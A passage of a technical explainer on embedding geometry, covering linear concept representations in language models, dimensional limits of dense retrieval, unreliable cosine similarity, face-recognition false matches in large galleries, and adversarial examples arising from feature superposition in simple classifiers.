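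To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They used 70% of the words in each category to estimate its vector. The remaining words' dot products with that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. The vectors must therefore capture something that the words in a category share. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

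They also altered the model's internal vectors by adding the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "plant". This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so a threefold change in the odds was not unusual for an individual pair of words.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. In the five-word example, an invented category containing only "dog" and "eagle" has the vector (½, 0, ½, 0, 0). Its difference from "animal" is (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼, 0), which is also perpendicular to "animal". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that any invented category gives this result if all the words' vectors are perpendicular to each other. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and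 only 2,048 dimensions, so its class directions cannot all be perpendicular, but after whitening most of them nearly are. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles and solids with categories made of unrelated words, and even with random numbers in place of the trained class directions. In one of their plots, "joy" and "sadness" were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

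Park replied that the plot had not used a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine similarity was 0.22. Park and colleagues also added two control experiments to a later version of their paper.

One control replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this result nearly trivial. If m and r are unrelated vectors, r · m is about zero, so r · (m − r) is about −‖r‖², which is not zero.

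The other control shuffled the class directions among the words and estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words. The right angles disappeared again in the shuffled data, where the cosines were about −0.2, but remained in the real data. This is better evidence, though it mostly confirms what the earlier test had shown, that category vectors extend to words left out of the estimate, and the right angles follow from that. When the parent's sample omits a word, the word's dot product with the parent's vector falls to about zero in the shuffled data but stays near the predicted value in the real data.

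*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the arrangement to the same kind of statistics that shaped word2vec's embeddings.

### Names of more than one token

These methods work on single tokens, but most names are longer. "Babe Ruth" has at least two tokens, and neither word alone identifies the baseball player, because "Babe" is also a pig in a film and "Ruth" is also a book of the Bible.

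Each layer uses an operation called attention to add information from other positions to a token's vector. In the language models behind chatbots, this information generally comes only from earlier positions, so in "Babe Ruth" the vector at "Ruth" can receive information from "Babe", but not the reverse. The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the model can combine all the parts of the name. Later layers can then add what training has associated with that combination, such as baseball, so researchers often use the last token's vector from a middle layer to represent the person or thing named.

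Attention also separates two people with the same name. Michael Jordan may be a basketball player or a well-known researcher in statistics and machine learning. In "the statistician Michael Jordan", the vector at "Jordan" can take in information from "statistician". In "Michael Jordan, the statistician", a model that uses only earlier text can't do this, because "statistician" comes after "Jordan". The vector at "Jordan" is the same as in "Michael Jordan, the basketball player", and only the vectors at later positions differ. Models that use the text on both sides of each token, as many text-embedding models do, don't have this limitation. But in both kinds of model, the vector reflects the information about the person in the context and contains no separate identifier. If the context fits both Jordans equally well, the vector doesn't determine which one is meant.

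In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) measured how well such vectors show which category a named thing belongs to. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used chains such as "Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia" from five domains, and kept only the items that a model already classified correctly in multiple-choice questions.

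For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they took the vector s at the last token of the name and a later layer's vector o for the answer, "Japan". They then approximated the model's calculation between the two by

o ≈ Ws + b

where W holds the average rate at which each number in o changes with each number in s. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy had its own W. Running this formula backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors of places. The predicted country for Osaka is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with s. To test this on unfamiliar branches of the hierarchy, they estimated W from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, for example, and tested it on Asia and Africa.

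They also tested interventions. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the vector at "Paris", added the direction for Germany, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Domain | Correct category | Correct category, using a plain average of members | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
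| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% |

One successful intervention changed the model's answer for the baseball player Hank Aaron to "soccer player". Another failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. Because the method predicts each level separately, its answers can contradict one another. For example, it placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and it identified dolphins as cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but also classified them as fish.

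The method could not always change a category that it could read from a vector. On items common to all four models, it found the right category for 85% of people in Qwen3 14B, but only 25% of the interventions worked. For organisms, the figures were 80% and 12%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information driving this model's predictions may not be linear. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the settings were chosen for doing well on both measures.

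The method also worked best with 150–250 dimensions, which is far more than a single direction but a small part of the models' roughly 3,000 to 5,000. A map estimated in one domain often identified the right category in another. Interventions across domains mostly failed, however, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The sets of category vectors still had similar overall shapes. On a measure of difference in shape, two of the domains were 1.88 apart on average, compared with 4.87 between one of them and nouns from ordinary text.

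How often a relation appears in text also affects whether a model encodes it linearly. Lee and colleagues review a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear structure for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation. Suppose a concept's displacement and its probe are both (1, 1). If we double the first number in every internal vector and halve the weights that use it, the model's output does not change. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (½, 1) to give the same readings, so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8.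 If we regard the two versions of the model as the same, we cannot say that the probe and the displacement point the same way.

Which claims make sense therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we treat as irrelevant:

| Changes treated as irrelevant | What they leave unchanged | A claim this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances, angles | Adding a vector of length 5 changes the answer |
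| The same, and scaling everything equally | Angles, ratios of distances | Two concepts are perpendicular |
| Any reversible linear change, and shifts | Parallel lines, number of dimensions | Pairs of words share a direction of displacement |

Researchers can switch between using a vector and using only its direction without saying so. Yao and colleagues' main example is a well-known study of how chatbots refuse requests. One experiment added a vector to the model's internal vectors, and another removed that vector's direction from them. The vector's length affects the result of the first experiment but not the second. The two experiments therefore support different claims, but the study presents both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

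The model's design restricts the choice as well. In attention, the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, determines how much information passes between two positions. We can transform all the keys and make a compensating change to the queries without affecting any of these dot products, but the cosine similarities among the keys can change. One method of saving memory discards stored keys according to those similarities, so it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

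One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that these facts may hold only for that training run until someone finds the same angles in other runs. They consider the claim "this direction is the concept" incomplete unless it specifies whether the direction is a displacement or a probe, where in the network it lies, and which changes of coordinates preserve it.

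### Circles and spirals

Language models encode some concepts along curves rather than straight lines. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers used in two-digit addition arranged along a spiral in three other models.

The days of the week show why this conflicts with the displacement version. Suppose adding a fixed vector v to any day's vector always gave the next day's vector. Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero. All seven days would then have the same vector. On a circle, the days can be spaced 51.4 degrees apart, and moving to the next day is a rotation, so each step points in a different direction from the one before.

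The measurement version holds, at least for individual days. If the vectors have length 1, the vector for Sunday has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.62 with the vectors for Saturday and Monday, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 picks out Sunday correctly. But "day of the week" as a whole needs two dimensions. Yao and colleagues regard this as compatible with a linear hypothesis whose features can be planes as well as lines, but it refutes the version in which every concept has one direction.

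The GRU, an older type of network, departs further from the hypothesis. It can use a vector's length, rather than its direction, to encode a token's position in a sequence, so that different positions lie on different shells around a common centre.

A more radical view is that a concept consists of its relations to other concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work on numbers that treats a concept as the structure of relations that stays stable as the context changes. A direction found in one context would then represent the concept only as it appears in that context.

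### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) also uses directions, but assigns them to attributes such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs". An object has an attribute if its dot product with the attribute's direction exceeds a threshold. Each attribute thus divides the space into two halves, and a concept is the region where the halves for all its attributes overlap. If birds are defined as things that have feathers, lay eggs and can fly, adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region inside the bird region, for eagles.

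The regions form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept below both and a most specific concept above both. Xiong's proof of this is sound, but it holds for any table of objects and attributes, including a random one, so evidence about language models has to come from the experiments.

Xiong tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition. Another language model, GPT-4o, listed the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The directions reproduced these labels with F1 scores of 0.78–0.83 for animals, plants and foods and 0.70–0.75 for the two abstract domains, compared with 0.45–0.50 for random directions.

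Predicting which concepts fall under which others was harder. The method measures how strongly one concept shows the attributes that are prominent in the other. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. For plants in Mistral-7B, it scored 0.57, while a simpler method based on averages scored 0.61.

The combinations were less convincing. For the concept just above "dog" and "wolf", the top results correctly included "canine" and "predator", but also included "pet", which is wrong. For concepts below both, the method returned "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", which are all dogs but not wolves.

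If Xiong is right, a direction represents an attribute, and a concept such as "dog" is a region with many boundaries. Adding a single vector might then give an object fur without making it a dog. With firm boundaries, a penguin would fall outside the region for birds in the example above because it cannot fly. Xiong's scores therefore treat membership as a matter of degree, which again raises the question of where to draw the line.

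## Why unlike things can lie close together without any attacker

The losses described so far push unlike things apart only as far as the training examples require, and several ordinary conditions can still leave them close together. An embedding may have too few dimensions for all the distinctions users want. Cosine similarity may depend on something that training did not determine. The vectors may crowd into a small part of the space. A large enough collection also contains lookalikes by chance.

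### Too few dimensions

Dense retrieval returns the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the query's embedding. Suppose it has to return two of four documents, whose embeddings are arrows of length 1 in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west. The two arrows closest to a query are always neighbours on the circle, so no query can return north and south together. Only four of the six possible pairs can be returned, and moving the arrows within the plane does not increase that number. In three dimensions, all six pairs can be returned if the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

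Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit of this kind. Take n documents with embeddings of length 1 in d dimensions. For every possible set of k documents, there must be a query, also of length 1, whose dot product with each document in the set is at least 2γ higher than with any document outside it. The margin γ leaves room for noise and rounding. Then

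number of sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof compares two different sets, S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Choose a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T, with embeddings vᵢ and vⱼ. The requirement gives

u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. If we draw a ball of radius γ around every query, the balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so at most [(1 + γ)/γ]ᵈ of these balls can fit.

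Weller and colleagues illustrate the result with γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between the scores, which they consider roughly standard. With a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs of documents, 52 for all sets of ten and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

The last of those figures is misleading, because no number of dimensions can provide a gap of 0.2 for every set of 1,000. A query's gap cannot exceed the distance between the centroid of the wanted documents and the centroid of the rest, and for a typical set of k documents from a large collection, that distance is at most about 1/√k. Wang, Yin and colleagues derive this ceiling in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*. When k is 1,000, the ceiling is about 0.03, and the formula requires about 1,900 dimensions for a gap of that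 size.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that a constant multiple of k log(n/k) dimensions is both necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gaps. Because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, they think it explains why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers can serve collections of billions of items.

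The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper gave a different bound, which required no margin. The current version replaces it because, without a margin, the necessary dimension depends only on k and not on the size of the collection. Wang and colleagues show that 2k dimensions are always enough for dot products. For pairs, the construction gives each document its own number t and places it at the point (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents at t = a and t = b, choose the query whose scores equal, up to a constant,

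−(t − a)²(t − b)²

This is zero for the two wanted documents and negative for all others, so four dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from any number of documents. The drawback is that the method needs high precision. With 101 documents evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a query for those at 0.50 and 0.51 scores them only 0.00000004 higher than the one at 0.49, so slightly rounding the stored vectors could change the result.

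### A simple task that embedding models fail

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short profile of an invented person who likes just under 50 things, such as quokkas or apples. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs. The queries use nearly all of these pairs, so a model must be able to return almost any two of the 46 together.

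The score is recall, the share of the right documents that appear among the top results. A smaller version of the test contains only the 46 people, so random guessing would give a recall of 4.3% in the top two results.

| System | 50,000 people, top 2 | 50,000 people, top 100 | 46 people, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 numbers) | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
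| Promptriever (4,096) | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The top three systems represent each profile by a single vector. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the profile for each query token, and adds up the scores. BM25, a decades-old formula that counts shared words, does well because the queries repeat the profiles' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things in the small version's profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

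Weller and colleagues attribute these failures to limited dimension, but the evidence is weak because LIMIT needs very few dimensions. Their formula gives a lower bound of 9 dimensions for retrieving every pair from 50,000 documents with a margin of 0.1. That doesn't prove 9 are enough, but when they adjusted vectors directly by gradient descent, without any text or network, they solved the 46-person version in 12. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 5 dimensions are enough for the full dataset if no margin is required.

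Weller and colleagues ran the experiment with freely adjusted vectors in up to 45 dimensions. Extrapolating from those runs, they suggest that 1,024 dimensions could not represent all pairs in a collection of more than about 4 million documents. But the construction above shows that the space itself has no such limit, so the figure must partly reflect the training method. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions.

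In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to how models encode queries. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched for any vector that would rank the right documents above all the others. On LIMIT they always found one, even with DistilBERT, a small model whose vectors have 768 numbers. Yet DistilBERT's own query vectors had a recall of only 0.2%. Across 20 datasets, the document vectors allowed a recall above 95% in nearly every case, while the models' own query vectors rarely reached 50%.

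This search used the right answers, so it shows that good query vectors exist, but not that a model can find them from the text of the query. Wikum and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding on 700 of the LIMIT queries. It learned those perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% on the other 300, although their answers came from the same 46 people.

Results of such training vary widely. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar profiles that listed different likes, which raised recall in the top ten to 2.8% at most. They concluded that unfamiliar material did not cause the failure. Archish S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after training raised recall in the top ten from about 1% to about 40%. The three groups used different models, divisions of the data and cut-offs, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Archish S and colleagues' training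 also lowered recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search test, by more than 40%. A system with a vector for each token reached 98% on the new task and lost only about 1% on MS MARCO.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning to place queries can be hard in principle. In their artificial task, each digit of a document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one word, such as "insulated" to "lightweight", can therefore send a query for a waterproof jacket to completely different documents. A small network could represent the rule exactly, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, this limit applies to common forms of gradient descent. However, a method that examines individual examples can solve the task quickly,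 and ordinary searches may not resemble this task at all.

Too few dimensions can still be a problem when many documents are relevant to each query. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of tasks, indexed by a number m, for which a single-vector embedding needs exponentially many dimensions in m to rank the documents correctly, even without a margin. Limited dimension also forces features to share directions, which makes them interfere with one another.

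### When training leaves the cosine open

A recommender system, such as one that suggests films, often learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Engineers then find similar items by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that these similarities can be arbitrary, because training on dot products can leave the angles between item vectors undetermined, as it does for the concept directions of a language model.

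Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. The cosine similarity of the films is 0, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0.

Now multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. The films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (⅔, 1). The predicted scores are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the same is true for every other user and film. But the cosine similarity of the two films is now

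(3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

If we instead divide the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8. The films can therefore look alike, unrelated or opposite while the model's predictions stay the same.

Whether training determines the cosines depends on the penalty for large numbers that developers add to the loss to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. One depends only on the products of user and item vectors, which do not change when we rescale the coordinates, so all rescaled versions of the model are equally good. The other penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. In the example, the squared lengths of the three vectors add up to 9 before the rescaling and about 21 afterwards, so the two versions receive different penalties. The only freedom left is to rotate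 the vectors, which does not change their cosines.

Developers may have good reason to choose the first penalty, since it gave better predictions on new data in earlier experiments. In the extreme case where a model has as many dimensions as items, this penalty permits a scaling in which every item has a cosine of zero with every other.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three permitted rescalings of the same model gave very different similarities between the items. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of the true similarity between real items.

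The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. The problem does not arise for FaceNet, ArcFace or CLIP, because their losses depend on the distances or cosines themselves. The second penalty makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it produces the best similarities. They suggest either training on cosines directly or comparing the model's predictions. In the second approach, two users are alike if the model predicts similar scores for them across all items, and the rescaling does not change those scores.

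### Crowding into part of the space

Even when training determines the angles, the vectors may favour some directions over others, which is called *anisotropy*. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarises research reporting that in many text models, all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, almost entirely because they share the 10. If every vector in the collection has that 10, it doesn't help distinguish them, and without it these two are perpendicular. In such a model, a similarity of 0.9 may be low enough to suggest that two texts are unrelated.

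Subtracting the centroid of the whole collection removes the shared part. But the remaining variation may also be uneven, and one measure of this is the participation ratio. It starts from the directions in which the vectors vary most, all at right angles to one another. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances in these directions, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio of a set of vectors is d when their variance is equal in all d directions, and 1 when all of it lies in a single direction. In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) calculated a participation ratio of only 123 for 3.5 million 4,096-dimensional vectors from the tenth layer of LLaMA-2 7B.

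The other 3,973 dimensions are not necessarily empty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and each of the other 4,095 has a variance of 0.1. The ratio is then 26, even though those 4,095 directions together hold 80% of the total variance. The figure of 123 also describes the internal vectors of only one model. An embedding model trained to keep different texts apart may use its space more evenly.

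The effect on search could nevertheless be large. Suppose, in a simplified version of LIMIT, that each thing people like has its own random direction, and that a profile's embedding is the sum of the directions for its 48 things, scaled to length 1. A query for one of those things then has a cosine of about 1/√48, or 0.14, with the right profile. Its cosine with a wrong profile is zero on average, but varies randomly by about 1/√d. The number of wrong profiles, out of 50,000, that we should expect to score higher than the right one depends heavily on d:

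| Dimensions | Typical cosine with a wrong profile | Wrong profiles ranked above the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | almost none |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | about 26 |
| 123 | 0.090 | more than 6,000 |

So a model with 4,096 dimensions could do very well on this task if it used them all evenly, but would do very badly if its embeddings behaved like random vectors in 123 dimensions. Weller and colleagues similarly suggest that Promptriever, which scored best among the single-vector models, may use more of its space because its training included more varied instructions.

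Word frequency is another source of unevenness. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water". Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs. Among the most frequent tenth of words, the experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold.

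Part of the effect arises because common words have more senses, but some of it remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses. For each of 39,621 words, they also measured the smallest ball that contained the vectors of ten uses. The ball tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.62. A single threshold therefore separates uses of a common word that mean the same thing, while the vectors of a rare word stay close together. Simply adding frequency to a formula that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the share of variation it explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

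The rarest tokens can be almost absent from the training data, because developers fix the vocabulary beforehand, sometimes using a different collection of text. If a model has separate tables for input and output tokens, training updates a token's input vector only when that token appears in the input. The vector of an absent token therefore stays close to its random starting point, apart from any general shrinking of the weights, and the later layers never learn to interpret it.

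Training changes the class directions of all absent tokens in much the same way. With cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes the class direction of every wrong token away from the current text vector. A token that is never the right answer receives only these pushes. Suppose two such tokens start with perpendicular class directions of length 1, and the pushes add the same vector to both, of length 3 and perpendicular to each. Their dot product is then 9 and their squared lengths are 10, so their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.9. They still differ only by the random difference they started with. In models that use one table for both input vectors and class directions, the input vectors of such tokens crowd together too.

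### Lookalikes in large collections

A false match rate that is negligible for one comparison can be serious in a large search. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, and it compares a stranger with N faces on file. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

| Faces on file | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
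|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | 99.999% |

These sizes are realistic. The largest gallery in NIST's current test of face search has 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that takes part in the test. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% when searching that gallery, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 1.2 billion. NIST therefore measures searches separately from one-to-one comparisons. Its false positive identification rate, defined in NIST (2021), depends on the number of people enrolled as well as the threshold.

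NIST's one-to-one test, which has had more than 350 entries, also uses a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, the software ranked 112th for comparing pairs of border photographs failed to recognise 1.08% of genuine pairs. A threshold strict enough for a search among 12 million people would reject more genuine pairs.

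The number of false matches grows even faster when an agency searches its own files for duplicates, for example to find people with two driving licences. A million faces form about 500 billion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 500,000 false matches.

Larger collections also contain closer lookalikes. Among 5,749 people, ArcFace places each person's centroid an average of 66.6 degrees from the nearest other person's. Random directions in about 75 dimensions would give the same average. If that pattern held, the nearest of 12 million strangers would be only about 56 degrees away. This extrapolation is rough, but it illustrates why a threshold that works well on a small test set may fail on a national database.

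Document search has a similar problem. Archish S and colleagues added a million passages from MS MARCO to SciFact, a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts. Recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% with single-vector embeddings, even though the new passages came from general web search.

The calculation for faces assumed that false matches are independent and equally likely for everyone, but neither assumption is correct. Some people resemble many others, so their searches return several false matches while other searches return none. This lowers the share of searches with at least one false match but leaves the average number unchanged. In dense retrieval, stored items that appear in the results of very many unrelated queries are called hubs.

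Identical twins are the clearest case of dependence. A person's twin is far more likely to pass the threshold than a random stranger, however small the gallery. NIST (2022) tested algorithms separately on identical and fraternal twins, because a false match rate measured on random pairs is a poor predictor of how often twins falsely match.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. Suppose one group's false match rate is ten times the average, or one in 100,000. Members of that group then run the 63% risk in a gallery of 100,000 faces that resemble theirs, rather than a million. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, partly because false positives were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and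 the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

The same article counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These are only the documented cases, and calculating an error rate would require the number of searches. If a police search returns the closest matches even when they fall below the similarity threshold, it will produce a lookalike whenever the suspect is not on file, and that lookalike is likely to be more convincing in a larger gallery.

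## Why a small change to an input can move it to another identity

An adversarial example, unlike a chance lookalike, is deliberately altered so that a network puts it in the wrong category. One explanation is that the network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own direction. When features share directions, changing one also changes how strongly the network detects others, and an attacker can make these side effects add up. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for simple networks and looks for the same pattern in image classifiers.

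### More features than dimensions

A network holds features in superposition when it represents more features than its embeddings have dimensions and can still recover them approximately. Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for how strongly the input shows that feature. The embedding is the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

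vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference, the false signal that other features produce because their directions overlap with vⱼ. It cannot vanish for every input, because there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular.

Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in a single number. The first feature raises the number by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so a positive number means the first and a negative number means the second. The reading fails only when both features occur, because they cancel out. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in 0.01% of inputs. A network that stored only the first feature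 would miss the second in 1% of inputs.

An attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs almost never do, so that many small amounts of interference add up in a single reading.

Many networks have more categories than embedding dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, separates 1,000 categories using embeddings with 512 dimensions, whereas the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse would need 999 dimensions.

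### The most efficient change

Take a network that computes its embedding in one linear step, h = Ex, where x is the input and E is a matrix of weights. As before, the score of each class is the dot product of its class direction with h. To move an input from class j to class k, an attacker has to increase the margin

(w_k − w_j) · h

Adding a change δ to the input adds Eδ to the embedding, which changes the margin by

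(w_k − w_j) · Eδ = g · δ, where g = Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

and Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns exchanged. Among all changes of length ε, the one with the largest dot product with g is the one that points the same way as g. The best change is therefore

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

If vᵢ is the direction in which the input's ith number moves the embedding, then gᵢ = vᵢ · (w_k − w_j). The attack changes each number in proportion to how strongly it moves the embedding from class j towards class k, even if that number is unrelated to either class.

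### Five classes in a plane

Suppose an input consists of five numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to compress the five numbers into two dimensions. It gives each class an arrow of length 1, spaces the arrows 72 degrees apart, and uses them both to build the embedding and to score the classes. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.31, and the other pairs have −0.81. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no five arrows of length 1 in a plane have a smaller sum of squared dot products.

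For an attack from class 0 to class 1, the values of wᵢ · (w₁ − w₀) are

(−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12)

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, which are neither the source nor the target. Starting from class 0's arrow, class 2's lies beyond class 1's, so evidence for class 2 moves the embedding in the required direction more strongly than evidence for class 1 does.

The table shows the effect of adding one-fifth of this profile to an input of class 0.

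| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.14 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.14 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.22 | 0.52 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

Class 0 still has the most evidence, so it remains the right answer, but the network now gives class 1 the highest score. The change in the table has a length of 0.37, and any length above 0.22 would have been enough. If the network had five dimensions and perpendicular arrows, the change would need a length of at least 0.42. It would also have to raise the evidence for class 1 to the level of class 0, so the new prediction would be correct.

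The formula maximises only the margin between classes 0 and 1, so a third class may score higher than both. Suppose an input has evidence (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2), which the network correctly assigns to class 0, and we add one-tenth of the profile. Class 0 still has the most evidence, at 0.83, but the scores of classes 0, 1 and 2 are now −0.12, 0.19 and 0.24, so the network predicts class 2.

### Attacks on small networks

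Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on tasks of this kind. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's prediction changed while the class with the most evidence stayed the same. They found attacks using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input along the gradient of the loss while keeping the total change within a set size. The cosine similarity between the attacks and the formula's prediction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random changes, it was about zero.

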